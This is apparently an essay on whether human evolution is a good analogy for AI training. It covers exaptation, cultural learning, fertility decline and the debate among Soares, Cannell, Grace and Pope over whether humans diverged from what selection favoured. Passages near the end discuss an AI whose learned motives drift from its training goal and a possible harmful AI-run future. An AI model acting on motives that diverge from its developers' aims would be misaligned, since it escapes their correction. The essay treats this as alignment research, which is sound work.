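Palaeontologists Stephen Jay Gould and Elisabeth Vrba coined a word for this kind of reuse in *Exaptation* (1982). An exaptation is a trait that selection favoured for one function, or for none, and that later serves another. Feathers are the standard example, since dinosaurs that could not fly had them, probably for warmth or display. Gould and Vrba wanted to stop biologists from inferring a trait's origin from its present use. The example also counters Wallace's claim that an organ can't be ready for a use that does not yet exist. Feathers were ready for flight in the sense that they happened to suit it, which required no foresight.

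Biologists disagree about how much of the mind to explain by exaptation, the reuse of evolved traits for new purposes. Pinker believes natural selection favoured human reasoning because it was useful, so he thinks exaptation need not have a leading role in explaining its origin. He uses exaptation only to explain how people later extended reasoning to science, law and similar fields.

Reading shows how reuse can work inside a single brain. People began writing a little over 5,000 years ago, and most people could not read until the last two centuries, so selection has had almost no opportunity to produce a brain area for reading. Yet skilled readers have a small region on the underside of the left hemisphere that responds strongly to written words. It lies in nearly the same place in readers of English, Chinese and Hebrew. Adults with damage there can lose the ability to read but still speak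 and even write normally.

In *Cultural Recycling of Cortical Maps* (2007), Stanislas Dehaene and Laurent Cohen propose that when a child learns to read, reading takes over a part of the visual system that already recognises objects, because its existing properties suit the task. This region responds to fine detail at the centre of vision and to how lines meet, and it is well connected to the language areas. They call this process neuronal recycling. An exaptation usually becomes established in a population over many generations, whereas recycling happens in each child through practice, with no genetic change.

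The old function should then still affect the new one, and mirror writing seems to be an example. An animal benefits from recognising a tiger whichever way it faces, so the visual system tends to treat mirror images as the same thing. This gets in the way when young children learn the letters b and d, and many confuse them or write them backwards until they unlearn the habit.

Some neuroscientists object that the region is not a reading area, because it also responds when people name pictures or perform other tasks. That objection does little to weaken the idea of reuse and may even support it. A bigger limitation for the transfer claim is that the region is not enough for reading on its own. Human visual systems were suitable for reading for tens of thousands of years before anyone invented writing, and children today still have to be taught to read.

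*Triadic (ecological, neural, cognitive) niche construction* extends the idea of reuse to evolutionary time. It sketches a scenario in which tool use and language could have developed from the control of reaching movements, with an expanding brain supplying extra tissue for new functions. This scenario is much harder to test than an account of reading, because researchers can watch children learn to read.

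### Knowledge that no individual could invent

The explanation so far has been mostly about individual minds. In *The cultural niche*, Boyd, Richerson and Henrich (2011) argue that this emphasis is wrong. They accept that the average person is smarter than the average chimpanzee, but they think nobody is smart enough to work out alone how to survive in even one of the places where foragers live. People manage it, they say, through cumulative culture, in which each generation starts from what the last one learned.

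Their chief example is King William Island in the Canadian Arctic, where average winter temperatures are between −25 and −35°C. The Inuit there wore layered clothing of autumn caribou skin and lit their snow houses with seal-fat lamps. They had no springy wood for bows, only driftwood, horn and antler, so they made short bows and lashed a web of sinew along the back, the side that stretches when an archer draws the bow.

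Sir John Franklin's British naval expedition became trapped in the ice beside this island in 1846. It had a large library and food for three years, and its members had two years to learn to live off the land, but none survived. In *Culture*, a short essay for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd writes that 129 people died in a region where Inuit had raised children for at least 700 years. The Norwegian explorer Roald Amundsen spent two winters on the island from 1903. He asked local people to teach him to make skin clothing, hunt seals and handle dog sleds, and he and his crew came through safely.

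Differences in health and group size complicate this comparison. Franklin's men had scurvy and possibly lead poisoning, which would have hindered both thinking and hunting. They also far outnumbered Amundsen's small crew or a typical Inuit band, and the land might not have fed 129 people however well they hunted.

A case from northwest Greenland avoids some of these problems, because the people were Inuit. In the 1820s an epidemic apparently killed many of the older and more knowledgeable Polar Inuit, and custom required the survivors to bury the dead with their possessions. The survivors remembered kayaks, fishing spears and bows but could not make them. They could no longer hunt caribou, and they caught few of the fish in their streams. About 40 years later, Inuit from Baffin Island arrived with the missing tools. The Polar Inuit adopted them at once, and their population, which had been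 falling, began to grow. This seems a good test of unaided ingenuity, because the Polar Inuit had failed to reinvent the kayak before the visitors came, even though they had every reason to and knew roughly what one looked like.

Pinker can reply that his theory includes language and learning from others. Boyd and colleagues acknowledge this, but object to the assumption that copying is useful to a population simply because it is cheaper than finding things out. A simple model explains why. Suppose, with invented figures, that behaviour suited to current conditions is worth 10 units of fitness, and that discovering it for oneself costs 4. Imitators pay nothing. While they are rare, they mostly copy people who have recently learned for themselves, and they do better than the learners. As they spread, they increasingly copy other imitators, whose behaviour may be out of date because conditions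 have changed. Imitation stops spreading when the two strategies pay equally:

Learning for oneself: 10 − 4 = 6

Imitating, when the copied behaviour is right 60% of the time: 0.6 × 10 = 6

Everyone now has an average fitness of 6, which is what everyone had before anybody imitated. Cheap copying has gained the population nothing.

Copying has to do something more to benefit a population, and Boyd and colleagues describe several possibilities. People can learn for themselves when the evidence is clear and copy when it isn't. They can copy whoever is most successful, even without knowing which part of that person's method matters. They can also build on what they copy. A small random change to a decent bow has nearly an even chance of improving it, while a large one will almost always make it worse. Improving a good bow is therefore much easier than designing one, but if makers can't pass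 on their improvements, the next generation has to start again.

A technical advance may require little insight, as the history of the Greenland kayak shows. Hunters in West Greenland could not fire guns from their kayaks, because the boats veered off course as soon as the hunters stopped paddling. In 1824 a respected hunter named Jens Reimer fixed a partly submerged board to his stern to imitate a European ship's rudder. It was noisy and kept coming loose. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their boards below the waterline out of embarrassment. The hidden boards turned out to steady the kayak well enough for shooting, and over the next 50 years small improvements turned them into a proper keel.

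If culture works like this, people should often follow useful practices without understanding them. In Fiji, women avoid certain fish during pregnancy and breastfeeding, and these taboos reduce poisoning from toxins in the fish. The women share the taboos but explain them differently. In experiments, when an adult shows how to open a puzzle box and includes some pointless steps, children copy those steps too, while chimpanzees mostly leave them out. Copying every step is the better habit in a world full of techniques that nobody fully understands.

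In *Humans Have Evolved Specialized Skills of Social Cognition* (2007), Esther Herrmann and colleagues gave the same tests to 105 children aged two and a half, 106 chimpanzees and 32 orangutans. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as following a reward as it changed places or choosing a tool that would reach it. Others were social, such as copying a solution or following someone's gaze. The children and the chimpanzees both scored about 68% on the physical tasks, and the orangutans scored 59%. On the social tasks, the children scored about 74%, while both kinds of ape got only about a third right.

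Herrmann and colleagues conclude that humans have a special early talent for learning from others, which later gives them access to all of their culture's knowledge. This fits the cultural account well, although the apes were at a disadvantage because a human tested them. The children were also only toddlers, and the equal scores on physical tasks would not last. By the age of ten a child is far ahead of any chimpanzee, and we cannot tell from the experiment how much of that lead comes from teaching and how much from a brain that is still growing.

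### What did selection favour?

People who use the evolution analogy usually say that selection shaped human minds for foraging. This could mean only that people foraged while their minds evolved, which is undisputed. The stronger claim, that the demands of foraging drove the growth of the brain, is less certain because social life could have driven it too, and the two influences are hard to separate in a species that forages in groups.

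Mauricio González-Forero and Andy Gardner tried to separate the ecological and social causes of human brain expansion with a mathematical model in *Inference of Ecological and Social Drivers of Human Brain-Size Evolution* (2018). In the model, brain tissue takes energy to grow and maintain, but it supports skills for obtaining energy. Individuals face challenges from nature, alone or in cooperation, and compete with one another, individually or in groups. The model produced brains and bodies of human size when about 60% of the challenges were individuals against nature, 30% were groups cooperating against nature, and 10% were groups competing with each other. Competition between individuals hardly contributed. Cooperation on its own tended to shrink the brain, because each individual could rely partly on the brains of others.

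These percentages favour the foraging account, but they describe a mixture that would have been enough to produce human brains under the model's assumptions, rather than measure what our ancestors faced.

González-Forero's later paper, *Evolutionary–Developmental (Evo-Devo) Dynamics of Hominin Brain Size* (2024), makes it harder still to say that large brains were "selected for". Its model reproduces the brain and body sizes of seven species in the human lineage, but selection in the model acts on fertility, through the number of egg-bearing follicles that mature late in development, and not directly on brain size. Brains grow because development links the two traits, so changes that increase one increase the other. This link appears only when life is ecologically difficult and, it seems, when culture accumulates. If the model is right, foraging and culture were conditions for the brain's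 growth, but selection did not favour large brains themselves.

Comparisons among living primates also provide evidence. In the 1990s Robin Dunbar made the social explanation popular by showing that primates in larger groups tend to have a larger neocortex, the outer layer of the brain. Alex DeCasien, Scott Williams and James Higham then compared more than 140 species in *Primate Brain Size Is Predicted by Diet but Not Sociality* (2017). After allowing for body size and shared ancestry, they found that fruit-eaters had larger brains than leaf-eaters, while group size predicted little. Fruit is scattered and seasonal, so finding it takes memory and planning. But Lauren Powell, Karin Isler and Robert Barton reported in the same year that such results depend on which set of brain measurements researchers use. According to *The coevolution of cognition and sociality*, social life and intelligence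 influence each other, which makes social causes harder to study, and work on them lags behind work on foraging. The foraging account may therefore look stronger partly because it is easier to test.

Nisioti and Moulin-Frier (2020), in *Grounding Artificial Intelligence in the Origins of Human Behavior*, review other hypotheses for AI researchers, including one that a rapidly changing climate in East Africa favoured adaptability in general. *The evolution of language by sexual selection* argues, much as Wallace did, that human intelligence goes far beyond what life on the savannah required, and proposes that mate choice was responsible. A mate's preference could push a trait well past its practical use, as it did with the peacock's tail.

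*The origins of human cumulative culture* combines foraging and culture, proposing that foraging came to depend so heavily on shared knowledge that selection favoured people who could pass it on and learn it efficiently. The paper notes that most of the abilities researchers once thought unique to humans have now been found in other species to a lesser degree. If foragers' minds evolved to be taught, it is much less surprising that people can learn mathematics from a teacher. This proposal would be hard to confirm from fossils, and brain-size data do not distinguish it from other explanations, but it explains the comparison between apes and children better than a theory about hunting skill alone.

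### Where the transfer runs out

In his answer to Wallace, Pinker admits that people are not naturally good at abstract thought. Without teaching, people in most times and places have had exact numbers only for "one" and "two", then "many", and a rough sense of larger amounts. They expect a thrown object to carry a force that gradually runs out, as medieval scholars did, and they think species have fixed inner essences. Modern physics and biology contradict both beliefs, so students have to set aside some of what foraging prepared them to believe.

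How well people reason, even about simple logic, depends on the subject matter. The psychologist Peter Wason devised a task with four cards, each with a letter on one side and a number on the other. Suppose they show E, K, 4 and 7, and someone claims that every card with a vowel has an even number on the back. To check the claim, one must turn over E and 7, because only a vowel paired with an odd number would break the rule. Most people choose E alone, or E and 4, and usually fewer than a quarter get it right. But when the rule is that anyone drinking beer must be over eighteen, and the cards stand for a beer drinker, a cola drinker, a 25-year-old and a 16-year-old, most people correctly check the beer drinker and the 16-year-old.

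Leda Cosmides argued in *The Logic of Social Exchange* (1989) that natural selection had equipped people to detect cheats, who take a benefit without meeting its conditions. To rule out familiarity as the explanation, she made up strange rules, such as that any man who eats cassava root must have a tattoo on his face. About three quarters of participants chose correctly when a story presented cassava as a privilege that tattooed men had earned, but only about a fifth did when a different story made the rule merely a description of who ate what.

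Critics accept that content matters but dispute the explanation. Patricia Cheng and Keith Holyoak had already proposed that people learn general patterns for permissions and obligations from experience. Ken Manktelow and David Over found that people also do well on safety rules, such as wearing gloves to clean up blood, where nobody is cheating anyone. Dan Sperber, Francesco Cara and Vittorio Girotto improved performance on descriptive rules by making the exceptions more relevant to the reader. The two versions of the task also differ slightly, since looking for people who break a rule is not the same as finding out whether a rule is true. None of these explanations supports the idea that people have an all-purpose ability to recognise the same logic wherever it occurs. Someone who can catch an under-age drinker may fail the same problem in letters and numbers, unless they have had lessons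 in logic.

Pupils usually reach calculus after ten or more years of mathematics lessons, if at all. Pinker describes even the first steps in mathematics as forming analogies, with children getting beyond "one, two, many" by connecting rough quantities, positions along a line, and the order of the counting words.

Foraging also takes a long apprenticeship, so the years needed to learn mathematics don't by themselves show that it is unnatural. Pinker cites Hillard Kaplan's finding that hunter-gatherer men don't produce as much food as they eat until age 18, and reach their peak at 32. Richerson and Boyd (2020), in *The human life history is adapted to exploit the adaptive advantages of culture*, attribute the long human childhood to dependence on culture. But young hunters learn largely by watching, playing with small versions of adult tools and joining in. Hardly anyone learns algebra that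 way, and societies have had to invent schools to teach it.

### Brains and culture

How much of the transfer is due to brains and how much to culture depends on who is being compared. Chimpanzees raised in human homes never learned algebra, so the difference between a chimpanzee and a mathematician must partly lie in their brains. But nearly everything that separates a mathematician from a forager of 70,000 years ago accumulated through culture. By that time people in Africa behaved much as later foragers did, and Wallace had noticed that prehistoric skulls were about as roomy as modern ones. People with brains much like ours lived for well over 60,000 years without writing.

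Researchers still disagree about how much the brain had to change. *Cognitive novelties, informational form, and structural-causal explanations* argues that small changes to an ape-like mind were enough, mainly in social tolerance, self-control, working memory and attention. On this view, reading and mathematics then came from the learning environments that people built for their children. Pinker attributes much more to selection, including the shaping of intuitive theories and grammar. The toddlers' scores on physical tasks give some support to the first view and the vine in the armadillo burrow gives some to the second, but neither is conclusive.

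The speed of the change is easier to attribute to culture. Boyd, Richerson and Henrich observe in *The cultural evolution of technology* that until recently human artefacts were not obviously more complex than those of some animals with limited intelligence and no cultural learning. The difference culture made was in how quickly people could produce well-adapted tools. Soares is right that rocketry did not require generations of selection among engineers, but engineers did discard many unsuccessful rockets and keep records of the ones that worked. Pope's case against the analogy centres on this role of culture.

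The human record therefore supports the claim that the ability to learn transfers to new subjects. Selection in foraging conditions produced brains that can learn rocket engineering, but not brains that can do it untaught. Rocket engineers practise on equations and engines for years, with teachers and failed tests to correct their mistakes. The nearest counterpart in AI would be a system that learns an unfamiliar subject well when it gets lessons and feedback. A system that performs well in a subject with no training in it would be generalising further than any forager did.

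## Contraception and fertility: do humans pursue what they were selected for?

People decide how many children to have using the same reasoning ability that got them to the Moon. Supporters of the evolution analogy treat those decisions as their best evidence for the divergence claim. But birth records and studies of foragers indicate that people limited their families long before the pill and also wanted children for their own sake, which complicates the usual story about sex and the pill.

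### How far fertility has fallen

The total fertility rate is the number of children a woman would have over her life if current birth rates at each age stayed the same. The United Nations' *World Population Prospects 2024* puts the world rate at 2.25, down from 3.31 in 1990. In 1970 it was 4.8, according to Dawn's *Pakistan's fertility rate has declined, says UN*, which reports on a later UN study.

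Without migration, a population needs about 2.1 births per woman to keep its size. Two children replace the parents, and the extra 0.1 allows for girls who die before adulthood and for the slight excess of boys among newborns. N-IUSSP's *Did you know?* counts 131 of 237 countries and areas below that level in 2024, together home to 68% of the world's people. The United Nations reports that nearly a fifth of countries, including China, Italy, South Korea and Spain, have fewer than 1.4 births per woman.

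Global fertility may already be below replacement. Qazinform's *Global fertility may have fallen below replacement level for the first time* describes *Terra Incognita*, a 2026 paper in which the economists Jesús Fernández-Villaverde and Patrick Norrick adjust the UN's estimate for recent birth registrations. They put fertility in 2026 at no more than 2.19 births per woman and the worldwide replacement level at 2.20, though they acknowledge that the difference could be measurement error. Their national figures for 2025 are 0.87 for Thailand, 1.01 for Colombia and 1.35 for Iran, so very low fertility is no longer confined to rich countries.

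These figures are part of a longer change called the demographic transition. Before it, birth and death rates are both high. Death rates fall first, as food, sanitation and medicine improve, and the population grows quickly. Birth rates fall later, often after several decades. They began to fall around the end of the eighteenth century in France, and from about the 1870s in much of north-western Europe.

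By the 1930s, women in England and Sweden were having about two children each, or slightly fewer. Couples had relied on withdrawal, abstinence, condoms and abortion, which was often illegal. The contraceptive pill made it easier to have few children, but it did not go on sale until 1960, after most of the fall in fertility in these countries. The pill therefore cannot have been the main cause of the fall, which required couples to want smaller families.

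### Why richer societies have fewer children

The transition puzzles evolutionary biologists because it came when resources were growing. An animal with more food usually raises more young, and in many earlier societies rich men had more children than poor ones. But in Europe, better-off families were often the first to have fewer children. The anthropologist Monique Borgerhoff Mulder compared three evolutionary explanations in *The Demographic Transition* (1998).

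Having a small family might leave the most descendants when children are expensive to prepare for adult life. Suppose parents of two can pay for a good education for both, and each child later raises three children. Parents of five cannot afford this, and each of their children raises only one. The smaller family then has six grandchildren and the larger one has five.

The cause might instead be cultural. People imitate those they admire, and in an industrial economy, admired teachers, officials and professionals have often succeeded partly by postponing children. A preference for small families can then spread by imitation even if it reduces the number of descendants. There is some evidence for this idea. Researchers at Princeton University mapped the decline across the provinces of Europe and found that neighbouring areas with a shared language often changed at about the same time, even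 when their economies differed.

The transition might instead be a by-product of old motives in new conditions. Borgerhoff Mulder thought the evidence and newer models suggested that selection had shaped human psychology to seek material wealth. Wealth used to lead to more descendants, but if raising a child who can compete for good jobs is very expensive, people who seek wealth will have far fewer children than would maximise their fitness.

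Only the explanation that children are expensive to raise predicts that people with small families will have more descendants in the long run. Anna Goodman, Ilona Koupil and David Lawson tested this prediction in *Low Fertility Increases Descendant Socioeconomic Position but Reduces Long-Term Fitness in a Modern Post-Industrial Society* (2012) by following 14,000 people born in Sweden between 1915 and 1929 and three generations of their descendants. Descendants of people with small families did better at school and earned more, and the advantage was largest in families that were already well off. But they did not make up for their smaller numbers by having more children, so people who had more children in the first generation had more descendants in the last.

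Hillard Kaplan and colleagues had found a similar pattern in 1995 among about 7,000 men in Albuquerque, New Mexico, who had more grandchildren with each additional child. Neither result comes from an experiment. Couples who chose five children may have been healthier or had more help from relatives than couples who chose two, who might have coped less well with five. Sweden also pays for much of the schooling and health care that parents elsewhere must buy. Inherited wealth might also protect a family in a future famine or war, which data from four generations in a peaceful country could not show. Even so, the data give no sign that having only two children leads to more grandchildren, as it would if two were the better strategy.

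Daniel Pérusse tested the by-product explanation in *Cultural and Reproductive Success in Industrial Societies* (1993). He asked 433 men in Quebec about their social status, their children, and how often they had sex with each of their recent partners. He used the answers about sex to estimate how many conceptions each man might have caused without contraception.

The number of partners makes a large difference to such an estimate. Suppose each act of intercourse has a 3% chance of causing a conception, and no woman conceives more than once in the year. A man who has sex 100 times with one partner can then expect:

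1 − 0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.95 conceptions

A man who has sex 25 times with each of four partners can expect:

4 × (1 − 0.97²⁵) ≈ 2.13 conceptions

Status had no detectable relation to the number of children the men in Quebec had, but it accounted for as much as 62% of the variation in their potential conceptions. Pérusse concluded that without contraception and monogamy, high-status men would have had more children. On this evidence, men still pursue status and sex, and women still favour high-status men, but this no longer leads to high-status men having more children.

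The men reported their own sex lives and may have exaggerated, and people would behave differently without contraception. The connection between status and number of children also persists in some places. Rosemary Hopcroft found in 2006 that American men with high incomes had more biological children than men with low incomes, but this was not true of women.

### Limiting births before modern contraception

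In Yudkowsky's account, human behaviour served fitness fairly well until a late burst of technology that included contraception. He leaves out that earlier people also limited their families. David Lancy collects many examples in *The Anthropology of Childhood*. Among the Ache, foragers in Paraguay, parents killed about a fifth of their children. The Tapirapé of central Brazil allowed three children per family. During one period of fieldwork among the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended in infanticide, often because the mother did not yet have a settled partner.

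One critic of the analogy concludes from this history that the desire for sex was never enough to produce descendants, because a newborn dies if nobody looks after it. Selection must therefore also have favoured desires to have children and to protect them. The critic also concludes that people have always weighed these desires against others. Children are a burden to foragers, who must carry them from camp to camp, whereas farmers can put them to work and have larger families. On this view, people in rich countries still have the motives that selection gave them, but in modern conditions these motives lead to small families. Robin Hanson has likewise suggested that wealth is returning people to the attitudes of foragers.

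Killing or abandoning a newborn can even increase the number of children who survive. A mother who tries to carry two small children across a desert may lose both. Nicholas Blurton Jones studied this problem in *Bushman Birth Spacing* (1986), using records of the !Kung, foragers in the Kalahari whose births were usually about four years apart. He calculated the weight of children and food a mother would have to carry at different birth spacings. According to his analysis, which other anthropologists have disputed, closer births would have left mothers with fewer surviving children. If he was right, the !Kung had fewer births than they could have had and still left about as many descendants as possible.

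So evidence that earlier people limited births does not show that they acted against their fitness. It also does not show that having few children serves the fitness of modern parents, because the Swedish data suggest that larger families would have left them more descendants.

Comparing births today with births among foragers also overstates the difference in surviving children, because many of the foragers' children died. Gillian Bentley and colleagues found in 1993 that women in foraging societies had 5.6 births on average, against 6.6 in societies with intensive agriculture. Women in Thailand now have fewer than one. If about 57% of foragers' children lived to the age of 15, as Michael Gurven and Hillard Kaplan estimated for hunter-gatherers, 5.6 births would leave about three survivors. Over thousands of years the average number of survivors must have been closer to two, since forager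 populations hardly grew.

Parents who raise two children today leave about as many as a typical ancestor did, but they could raise more. An ancestor with two surviving children had often lost several others, whereas a modern couple with two has usually chosen to stop there.

People still want children. Jennifer Watling Neal and Zachary Neal (2022) found that about 22% of adults in Michigan neither had children nor wanted any. Some others were undecided, but most adults were parents or hoped to become parents. In European surveys, the average ideal is a little over two children. The wish for children has therefore persisted despite contraception, but most people who have it are content with two or three.

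### Is fitness the target of selection?

The same critic objects to saying that selection optimised humans for fitness. Selection favours particular traits, and which traits it favours can change. When soot blackened trees in industrial England, birds found pale peppered moths more easily and dark ones became common. Pale moths spread again after the air became cleaner. On this view, fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait and is not the thing selected.

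The critic illustrates this with a moth breeder who likes pale moths. Colour in this example depends on one gene with a pale version and a dark version, and the population has 120 copies of the pale version and 80 of the dark. The breeder lets the palest moths reproduce. The next generation receives 5,400 copies of the pale version and 2,600 of the dark:

Fitness of the pale version: 5,400 / 120 = 45

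Fitness of the dark version: 2,600 / 80 = 32.5

The breeder was aiming at pale moths, and it would be odd to say that the aim was high fitness. The fitness figures measure the advantage that the breeder's choice gave to one version of the gene, and the calculation would be the same if birds had eaten the darker moths. By this reasoning, selection favoured people who cared for their children, and most people still do. The critic likens an AI trained to care about human values to these people, and so expects its good behaviour to continue when circumstances change.

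One respondent accepts the arithmetic but denies that a breeder's selection is like selection in wild birds. A breeder first chooses a colour, which then determines which birds reproduce. In the wild, reproductive success determines which colour spreads, so the favoured colour changes while the standard remains reproductive success. Changing criteria are also common in AI training. A program that learns Go by playing against copies of itself may be rewarded for a tactic only until its opponents learn to defend against it. The critic answers that what counts as a winning position in Go stays the same, so training consistently pushes the program towards it, whereas selection can favour a trait in one period and its opposite in another.

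A further reply extends the critic's point to reinforcement learning. In one common algorithm, reward scales each change to the network's weights, so it measures how strongly training reinforces an action, just as fitness measures how strongly selection favours a trait. To predict what a trained system will do, one should therefore focus more on the actions that training reinforced and less on what the reward was supposed to represent.

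The two sides agree more by the end of the exchange than at the start. The critic accepts that a motive keeps operating when circumstances change, whatever its original effect on fitness, but he rejects the stronger prediction that behaviour will change until it is practically unrecognisable. His opponent thinks the weaker claim is enough to support the warning about AI, because broad motives such as curiosity and altruism are not tied to particular actions. New knowledge can therefore lead to unprecedented behaviour, such as the eradication of smallpox. The critic replies that people in any age would have understood why someone wanted to end a disease.

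Both are right about smallpox, but we can learn little about AI from the example because the people judging the new behaviour share the motive behind it. Ancient people would have welcomed the end of smallpox because they also feared disease. An AI's developers might not share its motives, and could find its new behaviour alarming even if the motives had been there from the start.

### Have humans failed by the standard of selection?

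Soares defends the plain version of the divergence claim in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* (2022). He points out that people regularly give up fitness for other things they value. In one of his thought experiments, someone offers to replace your enjoyment of beautiful scenery with a mechanism that calculates more accurately which places are safe and full of food, without making you any less attractive to partners. Soares expects you to refuse, and to notice that your reasons have nothing to do with the number of your descendants.

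He grants that people care deeply about their children but doubts that they care about their children's genomes. If your children could move into silicon bodies and leave their DNA behind, you would probably still love them. He also imagines an offer to kill you and use your atoms to spread your genes as effectively as possible, which a being that valued only its fitness would accept.

Some readers object that a hypothetical question, such as whether someone would give up the enjoyment of art for more offspring, cannot reveal what that person is optimising for. Saying yes publicly would put off potential partners, so even a secret fitness maximiser would say no. Others answer that people can ask themselves the question in private. *Deprecated*, a rebuttal that its author later withdrew by changing its title, treats someone who relies on proxies as a mediocre optimiser rather than no optimiser.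 That definition is so loose that it would include almost any successful animal.

Options that people already have provide easier evidence. A man could father far more children through sperm donation than through marriage, at little cost. In 2023 a Dutch court ordered one donor to stop after he had fathered at least 550 children. Few men try this, and most people find his behaviour disturbing rather than enviable.

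Soares separates this from a more controversial claim, that a future run by AI would be bad if the AI valued goodness only the way people value fitness. He reasons that small mismatches between two goals grow when an agent has the power to pursue one to an extreme. Evidence about human fertility can't establish this, since no human has had that kind of power.

Jacob Cannell, who writes about AI and the brain, reaches the opposite conclusion in *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023). He measures evolution's success by the number of copies of human genes. There are more than eight billion people and perhaps a quarter of a million chimpanzees, a ratio of over 30,000 to one. He therefore thinks human evolution is a spectacular case of successful alignment, and that Soares focuses on a detail of the design and ignores the result. Cannell adds that archaeologists have found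 no ruins left by intelligent dinosaurs or elephants, as they might have if intelligence usually made a species lose interest in reproducing and die out.

This last argument is weak, because no other species seems to have come close to human technology, and humans have had effective contraception for only a few generations. Cannell notes that ancient people used condoms and herbal contraceptives, but these were much less reliable than modern methods.

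The main reply to Cannell is that selection among genes favours those that become more common relative to their rivals, whether or not they make the population larger. Suppose animals with a certain gene leave 10% more offspring than the others, but the gene also makes them so aggressive that everyone's offspring die more often as it spreads. The gene can keep spreading until every animal has it, even if the population is shrinking by then. Something similar happened with trees. A plant that grows a trunk takes light from its neighbours, so trunks spread, but in a forest where every plant has one, they all use energy to make wood when they could have used it to make seeds.

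Cannell answers that groups and species also compete, so selection acts against genes that ruin their group. Most biologists accept that selection between groups can happen but consider it much weaker than selection within a group. He also says his argument doesn't depend on the exact measure of success, because humans would count as a success on any reasonable one. That is true of measures that add people together, but not of one that compares what each person does with what they could have done, as Soares does.

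Katja Grace, a researcher at AI Impacts, takes an even broader view in *Have we really forsaken natural selection?* (2024). In her view, the world tends to contain whatever is good at coming into existence and lasting, and genes are only one case of this. By this standard people were selected for existence, and she thinks they might do astonishingly well at it, perhaps by spreading to other galaxies. This surprises her, because the urges behind it formed in conditions very unlike today's. She also thinks there is a large chance that people will ruin their prospects.

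Several commenters object that this confuses the survival of a group with the fitness of an individual. Another thinks the result is less surprising because an agent with almost any goal has reason to survive and acquire resources, so an AI with bad goals might last just as long. The most useful comment is about descendants who have replaced their DNA with some other technology. These people have failed if selection rewarded copies of DNA, but succeeded if it rewarded copies of any hereditary material. Both descriptions fit the whole history of life so far, so that history can't be used to choose between them, just as there was no way to tell from the training mazes whether the goal was doors or red things.

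### One couple and three yardsticks

Much of this dispute arises because people judge the same behaviour by different standards. An example is a couple who choose to have two children when they could comfortably raise five.

The couple do not pursue fitness if we judge them by explicit motive, meaning what they are trying to achieve. They want a family, enough money and time for each child, and some years for other things, and they have never considered how to spread their genes.

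The couple had two children but could have had five, so they fall well short of their individual reproductive optimum, the best they could have done. A child carries half of each parent's genes, so two children amount to one full copy of each parent's genes, and five would amount to two and a half. Selection depends on how this compares with other people. If couples in their population have 2.25 children on average, two children reduce the couple's share of the next generation's genes by about a ninth, while five would more than double it.

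If the measure is the total number of humans, nothing has gone wrong, because the couple have almost replaced themselves in a population of more than eight billion. If every such couple in the world did the same, the population would slowly shrink but still be very large.

| Yardstick | What it compares | Result for the couple |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit motive | Their aims with the aim of spreading genes | They do not pursue fitness |
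| Individual reproductive optimum | Two children with the five they could raise | They fall well short |
| Species numbers | The human population with that of similar species | Great success so far |

Other people would get different results. Parents who raise as many children as they can because their religion encourages it may reach their individual optimum without any interest in genes. An infertile person who cares only about fitness has the right motive but no children. Soares relies mainly on motive, and Cannell mainly on the size of the human population.

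These measures do not matter equally for AI. Success in numbers is a total across billions of people who want different things, so it hardly matters if some of them have no children. If one AI system had as much power as all of humanity, there would be no other systems to make up for its failings. Cannell's measure would be more relevant if there were many systems of similar power. Motive is the better measure for predicting what a system will do in a new situation, because the results so far may only reflect circumstances that are about to change.

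### Would selection close the gap?

Cannell also argues that selection would correct the divergence by itself, and this argument does not depend on his choice of measure. If too many people lose interest in having children, those who remain interested will produce most of the next generation, and any genes that contribute to their interest will become more common.

The mechanism is easy to see with 100 invented couples. Twenty have no children, 20 have one, 40 have two, 15 have three and five have four. That makes 165 children, or 1.65 per couple. But larger families contribute more of the children, so the average child comes from a family of:

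(20 × 1² + 40 × 2² + 15 × 3² + 5 × 4²) / 165 ≈ 2.39 children

The difference between 2.39 and 1.65 is 0.74. If children inherit a fifth of this difference, the next generation will average about 1.80 children per couple. If nothing else changed, three such increases would bring the average back to 2.1 in roughly 90 years.

Jason Collins and Lionel Page built this effect into population forecasts in *The Heritability of Fertility Makes World Population Stabilization Unlikely in the Foreseeable Future* (2019). The UN assumes that fertility in countries that have completed the transition will settle near a long-term average. It projects 1.8 births per woman for the world by 2100, according to Università Cattolica (2025). Collins and Page instead treated fertility as heritable, and forecast that births in those countries would rise again over time and that the world population would grow larger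 than the UN expected.

The argument holds only if fertility differences keep passing from parents to children, and culture can interrupt this. In *Correlations in Fertility across Generations* (2014), Martin Kolk, Daniel Cownden and Magnus Enquist modelled people who acquire their lifestyle partly from their parents and partly from others. With a fixed set of lifestyles, fertility eventually rises, because people with many children pass on their lifestyle to more of them. But if new low-fertility lifestyles keep appearing, and children from large families adopt them, fertility can stay low.

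So far culture has changed fertility much faster than selection has. World fertility fell by about two and a half births per woman between 1970 and 2024, or roughly two generations. In the example of the 100 couples, selection raised fertility by only 0.15 births per generation. But genes can respond to selection within recorded history. Emmanuel Milot and colleagues (2011) studied the French-Canadian island of Île aux Coudres, where women's average age at first birth fell from about 26 to 22 over 140 years, and they attributed part of the change to selection on genes.

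One commenter on Cannell's post doubts that selection will have time to work. High-fertility groups are open to influence from the rest of society, and their members tend to have fewer children as they become richer. Technology also keeps changing, so a gene that raises fertility today may make no difference in a century.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith removes this last complication in a thought experiment where selection continues while technology stays fixed. Contraception would then be a permanent part of the environment, and selection would have unlimited time to act on how people use it. Any inherited tendency to have more children under those conditions, such as a stronger longing for babies, a dislike of contraceptives, or carelessness in using them, would probably spread.

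The number of children people have could then get much closer to the optimal number, but none of these tendencies requires anyone to care about fitness. After thousands of years, people might love babies much more than they do now and still have no interest in copying their genes. If technological progress then resumed and someone invented artificial babies even more lovable than real ones, many people might prefer them.

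## How far natural selection resembles AI training

Natural selection could take thousands of years to adapt people to the contraceptive pill, whereas gradient descent can start correcting a network's mistake within seconds. Critics of the evolution analogy think differences like this make human history a poor guide to AI. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, goes further than most critics and argues that humans gained their abilities so quickly for a reason that does not apply to AI.

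### The bottleneck between generations

In most species, each animal learns throughout its life, and what it has learned is lost when it dies. Selection then slightly changes which genes are common, and the next generation starts learning from the beginning. People are different because they teach others some of what they know.

Pope estimates how much difference this makes. He supposes that a brain updates itself twice a second and that a generation lasts 20 years:

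2 updates × 31.5 million seconds a year × 20 years ≈ 1.26 billion updates

He gives this as about 1.2 billion. Over the same 20 years, selection updates the genome once. If only 1 in 10,000 of the things people learn survives in culture, that leaves:

1.2 billion / 10,000 = 120,000

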